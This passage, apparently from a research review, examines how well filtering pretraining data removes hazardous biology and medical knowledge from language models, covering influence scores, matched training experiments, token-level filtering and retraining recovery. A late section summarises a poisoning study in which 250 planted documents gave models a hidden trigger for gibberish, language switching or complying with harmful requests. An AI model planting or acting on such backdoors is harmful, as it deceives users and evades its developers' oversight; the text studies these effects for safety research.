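| Common Corpus | 601 | 61 | 52 | 30 | 18.8%, 15.1% |

After the sentences were removed, accuracy on the Wikipedia facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, but this net figure understates how many facts were lost. The first model got 659 of the facts right, and the second got 261 (40%) of those wrong. The second model also got 158 facts right that the first had got wrong, which offset 60% of the loss.

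Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the multiple-choice format, because removing sentences about one entity also makes the model less likely to choose that entity as a wrong answer to other questions. For example, a model that has hardly read about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so more likely to choose Prague. The gains are therefore not evidence that the lost knowledge survived elsewhere, and the 40% is a better guide to how often removing the sentences removed the fact.

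That figure is also uncertain, and could be too high, since a fact counts as lost even if the model fails on only one of the three wordings. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind on Wikipedia and shuffled the sentences differently for the two, so some facts probably counted as lost or surviving by chance. On the other hand, the filter kept many sentences about common entities and missed some alternative names, so it may have left some of the evidence for the 398 facts that survived. Models can also guess some facts from related ones, or from how often a possible answer appears. The result therefore shows only that this filter did not remove the surviving facts, not that they were diffuse.

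The influence scores were mediocre at finding the sentences that stated a fact. The researchers used K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC, to rank sentences for each of the lost Wikipedia facts. Only 19% of the top ten sentences for each fact contained both entities, while 66% contained just one. The best of the three methods they tested reached 26% on a similar measure. Even 19% is far above chance, since only a tiny share of the roughly 5 million sentences they scored contained both entities. But deleting the top-ranked sentences would mostly remove text that doesn't state the fact.

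Some of those sentences may have had a real effect, since frequent mentions of Paris could make a model more inclined to answer "Paris" whatever the question. Others look like mistakes of the method. About 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name too much weight in a very short text. The same scaling produced most of the improvement in Chang and colleagues' fact-tracing test.

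### Indirect evidence for grammar

Grammar is more like a skill than a fact, because a speaker has to apply the same rule to sentences nobody has written before. Sindlinger and colleagues also ran their test on four grammatical patterns, asking models to choose between a correct sentence and an incorrect one. Removing sentences with reflexive words such as "himself" reduced accuracy on reflexives from 75% to 50%, the level expected from random guessing. For words like "anymore", which usually need a negative or a question, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%.

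These abilities disappeared more completely than most of the facts did, which doesn't fit the simple view that facts are localised and skills are diffuse. But the researchers had deliberately chosen patterns that were easy to isolate. A model trained on text without the word "himself" is unlikely to use it correctly, however widely the rest of its grammatical knowledge is spread.

The reflexives also show that rankings can mislead. Retraining had confirmed that the ability depended on the removed sentences, yet those sentences made up only 30% of the top ten in the K-FAC rankings, while an ordinary word search found them every time. Many of the other high-ranking sentences were related to the pattern without containing it. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "the boy hurt himself".

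*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* examines this kind of help for 15 grammatical patterns. The researchers trained five small models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used hand-written rules to set aside the direct examples of each pattern. From the remaining sentences, they took the 60,000 with the highest influence scores, about 2.5% of the text, and called these indirect evidence. They then retrained the models without them.

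For every pattern and in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of the same length and similar vocabulary. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Direct examples made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences in the full ranking, and never more than 34.1%, although this was still more than their share of the whole corpus.

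One pattern was that a reflexive must match the subject of its sentence even when another noun comes between them. The indirect evidence for it included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive and a matching subject but lacks the distracting clause in the test sentences. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen for similar vocabulary did less damage than removing the indirect evidence, which suggests that shared structure mattered more than shared words.

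The damage was also specific. Removing the indirect evidence for one pattern typically lowered the score on that pattern by about 11 points and on any other by 0.3 points. This is close to what one would expect of a localised ability, since a small set of sentences had a large effect on one pattern and little effect on the others. But only influence scores could identify those sentences, and a filter that looked for direct examples would have missed all of them. Removing them weakened most of the abilities without eliminating them, and generally did the most damage to patterns that the models had barely learned.

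### Tracing hazardous knowledge

None of these studies of pretraining data traced hazardous knowledge, and published work seems to have traced only proxies for it. Quirke and colleagues report one such experiment, on fine-tuning data. They took the version of O'Brien and colleagues' model made with the stronger biology filter, fine-tuned it on text related to WMDP, and traced its performance on the stricter set of biology questions to individual tokens in that text.

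They then removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and fine-tuned the model again. The loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. A rise of 0.062 means the probability of the right answer fell by roughly 6% of its previous value. Removing the chosen tokens raised the loss about 20 times as much as removing random ones, but the effect was still modest. Quirke and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the newly learned knowledge the model lost.

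The scores are probably more accurate than those in the pretraining studies. They came from MAGIC, which follows the whole training run, and in the GPT-2 test its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. But MAGIC needs a record of the training run and a great deal of computation, so it has mostly been used for fine-tuning. Most of the fine-tuning text in this experiment was already about biology. The experiment shows that some tokens in such text matter much more than others, but it can't show how much a model learns about biology from text on other subjects.

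The results on facts probably carry over, broadly, to the factual part of a dangerous capability, since knowing a property of a virus is similar to knowing the capital of a country. A specialised fact may well appear in fewer documents, which would make it easier to remove, but it may also appear under more names and in more varied wording, which would make those documents harder to find. Nobody has tested this with hazardous facts in a large model, and the models in which removal took away 40% of the known facts had fewer than 400 million weights.

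The results on arithmetic carry over much less well to troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Finding a slope takes one line, and many pages explain how to do it. Working out why an experiment failed takes many steps, which differ from case to case, and few documents set them all out. Ruis and colleagues' results suggest that a model would learn this mainly from accounts of people solving similar problems, most of which are harmless. It is unclear how similar the problems need to be. In the maths questions, documents that helped with one type of problem mostly did not help with another, which is some evidence that reading about car repairs would not teach a model to troubleshoot a virology experiment. But the models in that study were small by current standards, and Grosse and colleagues found that the connections between a question and its sources became looser as models grew.

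## Removing documents before training

Data filtering experiments involve actual retraining, whereas influence scores only predict its results. Researchers usually train two models with the same structure and settings on the same amount of text, but remove one topic from one model's text. If that model does much worse on the topic and about equally well on everything else, the missing text is almost certainly the cause, because the models otherwise differ only by chance.

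Removing a whole topic avoids the problem of redundant documents, because it removes all the documents that could replace one another. Comparing models trained with and without the topic does not require approximating the Hessian, and it works whether or not training ended at a minimum.

The result is harder to interpret when a capability survives, because the model may have learned it from text on other subjects or from documents on the topic that the filter missed. Even when a capability disappears, the comparison doesn't show which of the removed documents mattered.

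Filtering experiments are limited mainly by the computing time that training requires. Each full training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 hours of processor time, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. O'Brien and colleagues, who published the study in August 2025, used models with 6.9 billion weights, while other openly documented filtering experiments up to then had used models with fewer than 2 billion.

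### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford wanted to keep a model from learning the biology that WMDP tests. WMDP comes with about 24,000 scientific papers on that biology and about 66,000 on biology in general, which they used as examples of what to remove and what to keep.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document for about 6,000 specialised terms that rarely appear outside the papers in the first collection. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The rest went through a classifier, a small model that sorts documents into categories, and those that seemed to be about harmless biology or another subject were also kept. Filtering all the data added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

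Training also had two phases, the first on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text and the second on 50 billion tokens of a mixture that was half web pages and the rest mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, and questions with answers. The researchers put a lot of science into the second phase because a filter can only remove knowledge that the unfiltered model would have. They stopped once the unfiltered model got more than half of WMDP's biology questions right.

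The strong filter discarded every flagged document without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the first phase, about 34.5 million, and 9.36% of the documents in the second. The weak filter was identical in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%.

Training on less text might have made the filtered models worse, whatever the removed documents contained. The researchers therefore repeated some of the remaining text until each filtered model had trained on the same total of 550 billion tokens. With the weak filter, they also replaced the documents removed from the second phase with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, which kept the share of science about the same.

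### Correcting for guessable questions

The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on WMDP's biology questions, which shows less knowledge than it seems to, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. To identify guessable questions, the researchers gave three models only the answer options. Each scored between 50% and 55%, about twice what random guessing would achieve. The stricter set leaves out the 405 questions that all three models got right and keeps the other 868.

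The researchers also made a cloze version of the test, in which the model never sees the list of options and so cannot compare them with one another. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, corrected for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those where one option is "all of the above".

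| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The 868 stricter questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Cloze version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

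On the cloze version, both filtered models scored about 25%, the score expected from random guessing. With 1,076 questions, luck can move a score by a point or two. On the stricter multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above chance, so they had either kept some of the knowledge or found shortcuts that the stricter set had not eliminated.

Two other results suggest that the models used shortcuts. Manipulating their internal activations to push them towards right answers worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version. O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with false information and added the rewritten papers to the training data, hoping to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further, but the models' scores often went up. The false papers are unlikely to have taught the models the correct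 answers, so the researchers suspect that greater familiarity with the subject helped them guess.

However, the cloze test is so hard that even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, which makes a small amount of remaining knowledge difficult to detect.

Filtering lowered scores on the guessable questions by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 on the stricter set. Picking the right answer without reading the question must therefore depend partly on knowing the subject, for example which option makes biological sense. Discarding these questions probably removes some real knowledge from the measurement along with the shortcuts.

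A filter could also lower scores by removing exam-style documents, leaving the model less used to multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers further trained both the unfiltered model and the one with the weak filter on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had passed the term list. Both gained about 2 points on the stricter questions, and the gap between them remained.

The general scores barely changed on average, but one, on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 47% to 54% with the weak filter. Removing biology probably didn't cause that rise, so individual scores seem to vary by several points for other reasons. The researchers trained only one model with each combination of filters, so the 1.7-point drop on MMLU with the strong filter could be a real loss of ability or noise.

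A more serious limitation is that the filter's list of terms came from WMDP's own collection of papers, which includes papers that the test's creators used to write the questions. The filter was therefore unusually well matched to the test. If it let through text on a hazardous subject that WMDP doesn't cover, the scores would not show it.

### Whether further training brought the knowledge back

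Low scores could also mean that the filtered models contained the knowledge but didn't use it in their answers. To test this, the researchers trained the filtered models further on the WMDP papers. Their scores rose during 10,000 steps of this training, which covered 305 million tokens, but stayed below the unfiltered model's original score. None of the ten earlier studies the researchers used for comparison had tested a safeguard for more than 3,000 steps.

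For comparison, the researchers trained the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on unwanted subjects. Its score returned to about the original level after a little further training on the papers. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid much of the method's effect, but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

The Wikipedia result is the more revealing of the two because general articles are a poor source of specialised virology. A model that regains its score from them must already have had most of the knowledge in its weights, whereas the filtered models seem never to have learned it.

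The 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.06% of the models' pretraining tokens, and the researchers call this "not a very large amount". Anyone able to run the first hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good text on the subject to be harder to get than computing power, but they have not tested how much of it someone would need. In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resistant but not immune to retraining. O'Brien has also warned that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't hold up as models become more capable, and that people can still retrain a filtered model or put the missing information in its prompt.

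*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which used medical knowledge as the proxy, also found that filtering before training held up better against further training than unlearning afterwards did. Glarou and Jaggi also tried adding pretraining steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained on filtered data alone did. A model that has never read about a subject is evidently still quite easy to teach. Its resistance comes from having to learn the material from the beginning, and how long that takes depends on how much related knowledge it already has.

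### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025) describes a similar comparison at Anthropic. The researchers tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from the training data. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples.

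Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. This looks like a small change, and 2.9 points is indeed only about 9% of 33.7. But a model that knew nothing would still average 25% by guessing, so only the part of the score above 25% can reflect knowledge. The share of that part that survived is

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed about 33% of the score above chance. Each accuracy figure has a margin of 0.4 points, and at the extremes of those margins the reduction could be from 25% to 41%.

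The same calculation makes the two studies look more alike than their headline results suggest. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 46% of the above-chance score on all the biology questions, 47% on the stricter set, and all of it on the cloze version. Comparing the studies is still risky because they used different models and filters. Anthropic's figure also includes guessable questions. If some of the 8.7 points came from shortcuts that filtering didn't affect, the filter removed more than a third of the actual knowledge.

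Chen and colleagues expected an overly aggressive filter to reduce performance most in chemistry and biology, because harmless science is close to what they wanted to remove. At the filter setting they chose, performance did not drop significantly in these subjects or on general tests of knowledge, prose and code. Maths results were noisier, with filtering helping at some settings and hurting at others.

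They also found that choosing a filter is difficult. They built several classifiers and tested them on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. They compared the classifiers by F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the harmful documents and flags few harmless ones. A large model following written instructions scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

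The large model was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers used it as a second step after the small classifier. Training on data filtered by the small classifier alone produced the 33% cut. With the large model added, the trained model scored slightly higher on the test of harmful knowledge than it would have without any filtering. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial ones, and that written instructions may not capture what makes a document harmful as well as labelled examples do.

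This complicates any conclusion about where a capability comes from. Someone who had tried only the combined filter might have concluded that the knowledge was diffuse, because removing the "harmful" documents made no difference. The researchers read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove, but that only checks for false positives. A model could still learn the capability from documents the filter missed, which are hard to find by reading the ones it caught.

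Two-thirds of the above-chance score remained even with the better filter. Some of it may have come from harmful documents that the filter missed, and some from ordinary chemistry and biology that it correctly kept. The experiment can't separate these two sources, and it didn't test how quickly further training would restore the lost knowledge.

### What developers say they filter

Companies could run this kind of comparison on much larger models, but most publish only a sentence or two about their filtering. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are an important case because anyone can download and retrain them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight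 LLMs* (2025), which describes OpenAI's safety tests of the larger model, reports that the company also roughly halved the amount of text it took from several biology-related datasets.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the original filters just as briefly. It mentions the company's Moderation API, a tool for detecting harmful text, and its safety classifiers, and lists CBRN as one target alongside violence, hateful content and child sexual abuse material.

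Other developers give even less detail. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

O'Brien and colleagues examined several such statements in 2025 and found that none explained precisely what the developer had removed, how, how much, or how it had judged the result. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the study's senior researchers, blamed the lack of detail on competition and fear of copyright claims, but neither reason would stop a company from publishing a pair of test scores.

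Without such a pair, the scores of a released model are hard to interpret. In Meta's 2026 tests, gpt-oss-120b got 86.3% of WMDP's biology questions right. Only Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did better, by 0.1 percentage points. On a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%, compared with 27.3% for the next best model and 22% for human experts.

gpt-oss-120b still answers 86.3% of the questions correctly, which limits how much OpenAI's filter can have achieved on this test but doesn't show that the filter failed. Even if an unfiltered version of the model would have scored 100%, the filter removed at most 13.7 of the 75 points above chance, or 18%. If the unfiltered version would also have scored 86.3%, the filter removed nothing.

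But the score doesn't show where in that range the truth lies, or why so much survived. OpenAI may have aimed its filter at text more hazardous than anything in WMDP, which omits recipes by design. A high score would then be compatible with a filter that worked as OpenAI intended. The model also has about 17 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, was trained on trillions of tokens with an emphasis on science, and works through a question at length before answering, so it may be able to deduce answers that it never read. Llama is no substitute for an unfiltered version, because it differs from gpt-oss-120b in almost every respect and O'Brien and colleagues list Meta among the developers that mention pretraining filters.

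OpenAI's own test of further training also lacked a comparison with an unfiltered model given the same training. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology, and its safety advisers concluded that the model still fell short of the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. The filter may have contributed to this, or the model may not have been capable enough in general. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) identifies the same problem with Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of certain viruses, but nobody knows how well the model would have done with them.

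### A topic rather than a few documents

The matched experiments are good evidence that much of the knowledge WMDP tests depends on text that is recognisably about the subject. Removing that text lowered the scores substantially and hardly affected other abilities, and the models could not quickly recover the knowledge. If models had learned most of these facts from text on unrelated subjects, filtering would have made little difference.

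These results are much weaker evidence about how many documents within the topic matter. The strong filter removed 34.5 million documents, but this is only an upper limit because many of them were probably irrelevant. The weak filter removed about half as many in the second phase of training and had almost the same effect. When the researchers used the classifier in both phases, which put some of the documents flagged in the first phase back in, the model still scored only 35.3% on the stricter questions and 25.7% on the cloze version. The researchers expect better filters to achieve the same effect while removing far less data. Filters for individual tokens, such as the one Rathi and Radford used, can keep the rest of a document.

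The true number of documents responsible for the knowledge could still be very large. The narrowest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 0.94% of the documents in the first phase of training, or nearly 4 million. The researchers released a model trained with this filter but left that model out of their main tests. A more informative experiment would remove smaller and smaller sets of documents until the knowledge came back. Each set would require a new training run, and no published comparison of hazardous-knowledge proxies has done this.

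For a developer who wants to remove the knowledge, the exact number may matter less than what else the documents teach. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A company that wanted one version for vaccine researchers and another for everyone else would have to train each from scratch. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. The experiments so far have mostly used factual questions, where separation is likely to be easiest.

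## Filtering by token, model size and labelling mistakes

OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from phrases in English web pages, though its training data contained very little French. OpenAI gathered about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to and removed those that were not in English. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, or 0.025% of the text. One English page included a remark that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum", and another included a politician's French post with a translation.

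The model translated poorly. On BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations, it got 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its equivalent. It got 11.5 when translating into English, where its command of English helped. It had still learned some translation, and removing the source of that ability by deleting whole pages would have meant losing English pages because of a single phrase.

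O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. also filtered by keeping or discarding whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested whether a filter could remove individual tokens instead, again using medicine as the proxy.

### Tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, because even their largest model did badly on medical exams after training on general web pages. Their definition of medicine mostly followed the exams they planned to use, so it included physiology, neurology and virology but left out psychology, public health and childcare.

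The researchers labelled a sample of text using features from a larger open model, Gemma 2, then trained a small classifier on those labels to mark medical tokens. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" could belong to virology or to computer security. It marks phrases as well as keywords, so all of "insert the catheter" should count as medical.

They tried two ways of filtering the marked tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads a marked token, but training ignores how well the model predicted it. In the sentence "the nurse gave him insulin and he drove home", the model would not be trained to predict "insulin", but it would see the word while learning to predict "and he drove home". It could therefore still learn something about insulin from the words that tend to follow it. With token removal, a blank placeholder replaces each marked token, and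 training ignores the loss there too. The model never sees the word, but it has to learn from sentences with missing words.

The classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of the training documents. About 40% of all documents were up to 10% medical, and 37% were more than 10% medical. A document filter has to either keep the documents with a small amount of medical text or remove a great deal of other text with them. Rathi and Radford's document filter flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in them were medical.

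They compared the two approaches by training models with 521 million weights at filter settings that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then measuring each model's loss on medical papers and on biology papers. For the same increase in medical loss, filtering tokens consistently raised biology loss less than filtering documents did. The document classifier was more accurate at its own task, with an F1 score of 0.94 compared with 0.89 for the token classifier. But even when it correctly flags a half-medical page, the filter removes the non-medical half too.

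Medical capability is therefore localised in units smaller than documents, at least in this collection, but the total can still be large. When Rathi and Radford compared classifiers, they set each one to remove 20% of all tokens.

### Compute slowdown

A rise in loss on medical papers says little about how much a model has been held back, so Rathi and Radford converted it into computing power. They took a model trained on filtered data with an amount of compute C and measured its loss on medical text. They then estimated C₀, the compute with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is

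slowdown = C / C₀

A slowdown of 10 means training on filtered data took ten times as much compute as training on unfiltered data to reach the same performance in medicine. For the models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. By that rule, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights, and the model trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

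But the smallest model in the study had 61 million weights and would have used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to come from extending the trend for unfiltered models to sizes smaller than any Rathi and Radford trained. The exact ratio is uncertain, but a model that is worse at medicine than the smallest unfiltered one must still have a slowdown of several hundredfold.

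Loss also overstates the effect of token filtering. A model that was never trained to predict medical words will give them low probabilities even if it understands some of them, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss masking has this advantage. This objection applies less to their exam results, which were around chance, and to the models' answers to common health questions, which another model graded. Answers from the token-filtered models scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's answers, while document filtering had a milder effect.

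One question was how to treat a blood clot in an artery. The document-filtered model rambled but correctly mentioned blood thinners. The model trained with loss masking described the clot as an infection of the heart and liver.

### Why the gap grows with scale

Both kinds of filtering had a larger slowdown in larger models. The reason is that the loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute when the training data was filtered. Over the range that Rathi and Radford tested, the loss roughly followed a power law in both cases:

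unfiltered loss = a × C^(−α)

filtered loss = b × C^(−β)

Here a and b are constants, and β is smaller than α. Finding the compute at which the two losses are equal gives

slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

Since β/α is less than 1, the slowdown rises with C. If β were half of α, for example, training with 100 times as much compute would make the slowdown ten times as large. This is probably because a larger unfiltered model is also trained on more medical text, while the extra text for a larger filtered model includes only the medical text that the filter missed and text on other subjects.

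The filtered model still improves with more compute, however. In the same example, 100 times as much compute makes it as good at medicine as an unfiltered model with ten times as much compute as before. A growing slowdown means that filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones, but the weapons risk also depends on whether the filtered model is good enough to help. A large enough filtered model could be good enough despite an enormous slowdown.

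Token removal had a smaller but still considerable advantage when Rathi and Radford tested recovery by training the filtered models further on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token removal needed about nine times as much text as the document-filtered one, and 13 times as much as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed only about twice as much as the document-filtered one. This is consistent with the model having learned something from medical words that it read but was not trained to predict.

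### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even after tokens about that subject are removed from its training data. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

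Rathi and Radford suspect that the task is easy after token filtering because the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. A further test supports this. Classifiers trained on the activations of small token-filtered models roughly matched those trained on an unfiltered model at telling medical text from other text, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models' activations seem to mark medicine as unfamiliar but carry less information about the fields within it. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole forbidden subject, but would have trouble teaching it to refuse only part of one.

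### Missed documents and discarded ones

All these results depend on the quality of the labels. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. When labels are wrong, the model can learn something dangerous from a document the filter missed, or the filter can remove harmless text.

Suppose that a collection contains one million hazardous documents and the filter has a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. It catches 980,000 of them and leaves 20,000 in the training data. The total number it flags is

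980,000 / 0.44 ≈ 2,227,000

so it also removes about 1.25 million harmless documents. If the collection grew tenfold and the rates stayed the same, 200,000 hazardous documents would remain.

The figure of one million is an assumption, but the rates come from O'Brien and colleagues' tests of the list of specialised terms that served as their strong filter. The list had a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%. These rates do not describe their classifier.

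Neither rate is likely to hold for ordinary web text. About 36% of the test documents were hazardous by the researchers' definition, far more than in a normal collection, and false alarms make up a larger share of what a filter flags when real targets are rare. The strong filter flagged 34.5 million documents in the first phase of training. If 44% of them had been hazardous, nearly 4% of all web pages would have dealt with this narrow subject. That seems far too many, so the filter's true precision was probably much lower.

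The recall figure could also be too high. Most of the hazardous test documents were WMDP papers or a language model's rewrites of them as lectures, exams and articles, and the terms on the list came from papers in the same collection. The researchers drew the test's web pages from those the list had already flagged, so the test could not have contained a hazardous web page that the list missed.

Low precision did surprisingly little damage in *Deep Ignorance*, where general test scores hardly changed. For removal, missed documents are the bigger concern. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with the Gemma-based labels on 11% of tokens. To measure the effect of label errors, they flipped some of its decisions at random. Flipping 5% of them, for instance, would raise the error rate to about 15%. In models with up to 521 million weights, even a small increase in errors made filtering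 much less effective, though further errors mattered less once the rate was already high.

Filtering also worked much less well if it started late. When the first 40% of training used unfiltered text, the slowdown was about ten times smaller. Filtering most of the text is evidently much less effective than filtering all of it, although a good classifier would let through far less than 40% of the unwanted text.

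### How few documents a large model needs

Larger models generally learn more from each example, so the same 20,000 missed documents might teach a large model much more than a small one. The best-known evidence that a handful of documents can matter comes from a study of sabotage, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data to teach it to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

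The trigger worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text. This dilution hardly weakened their effect. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned one to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiment, increasing the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

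This is a good reason not to be reassured by a low percentage of missed text. But planted triggers are weak evidence about how a model learns a broad subject such as virology, because all 250 documents taught the same simple rule. Virology consists of thousands of separate facts, and a document about one may not help the model learn the others. If each fact needed 250 documents, 20,000 missed documents would teach only 80 facts, unless some documents covered several.

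The trigger phrase was also rare enough that ordinary text was unlikely to teach the model anything different about it. The models could already write German, or text of some kind, so the planted documents mainly had to teach them when to change their behaviour, which is closer to a tendency than a capability. Souly and colleagues say they tested only a narrow set of triggers, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. The German trigger also gradually became less reliable after further training on ordinary text.

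In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found that removing the fine-tuning examples that seemed most responsible for a model's habits usually worked no better than removing random ones. This negative result is about tendencies, so it is also a poor guide to how well filtering removes knowledge.

The comparison with triggers is more worrying for a single fact. If a few hundred documents containing one crucial detail got past the filter, the model might learn it despite the volume of other training data. However, someone who plants documents can make every one of them state the lesson plainly. Documents that a filter misses are more likely to mention the subject briefly or in unusual words, so they would presumably teach the model less on average. The trigger experiments don't measure how much less.

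### Filtering with an imperfect classifier

A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by having it flag any text with even a slight chance of being hazardous, which raises recall but lowers precision. Rathi and Radford argue that this can still be worthwhile for large models. An aggressive filter might remove nearly all the medical text and most of the biology text. A sufficiently large model could still learn biology from what remained, but it would have almost no medical text to learn from.

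They tested this by training models with up to 521 million weights, using increasingly aggressive settings of their best token classifier. As the models grew, the aggressive settings came closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other subjects. At any given size, though, more aggressive filtering also made the models worse at the other subjects. A developer would therefore need a larger model to make up for the discarded text.

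The argument relies on large models being able to learn biology from the small amount left after filtering, but a model that can do that may also be able to learn medicine from the few tokens that the filter missed. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of each subject remains. Rathi and Radford found that the first was stronger in their models, but they warn that filtering could become more effective up to some model size and less effective after that.

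Token classifiers also have an advantage when good labels are scarce. Rathi and Radford trained some of theirs on labels for whole sentences or documents, giving every token the label of its sentence or document. These classifiers were only slightly worse at picking out individual medical tokens, and the filters based on them still worked, though they improved less with model size. In another test, they trained larger classifiers on labels from small, weak ones. The larger token classifier became more accurate than the one that labelled its data, while the larger document classifier became less accurate. A token classifier gets many training examples from every document, which may help it average out individual mistakes.

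Real labelling mistakes may be less evenly spread than the random ones in the flipping experiment. Random flips leave a small share of the medical words from every speciality in the training data. A real classifier might consistently miss one speciality because its documents use unfamiliar terms, and the model would then be trained on everything in the collection about that speciality. Both cases could have the same average error rate, but the second could leave a specific dangerous ability almost intact.

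The labels in this study also came from models much more capable than the ones being trained, including Claude Sonnet 4. Rathi and Radford expect such a gap to be harder to find as the trained models become stronger. A company training its most capable model has no better model to label the data, although recognising that a passage is about virology should take much less skill than doing virology. Researchers hope that gradient routing will tolerate label errors better than filtering does, because the model may learn to sort unlabelled text.

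Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, but tested label errors and aggressive filtering settings only on models with up to 521 million. They say future work should measure how filtering scales in models with more than 7 billion weights.

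## What document removal leaves behind

Even if a filter removed every passage that states a hazardous fact, a model might still obtain the fact. It could infer the fact from harmless passages or get it from a document that a user supplies. Some of what developers want to remove may not come from an identifiable set of passages. For example, a readiness to help with harmful requests is a tendency rather than a piece of knowledge, and removing harmful text has sometimes made that tendency harder to control.

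### Facts that no document states

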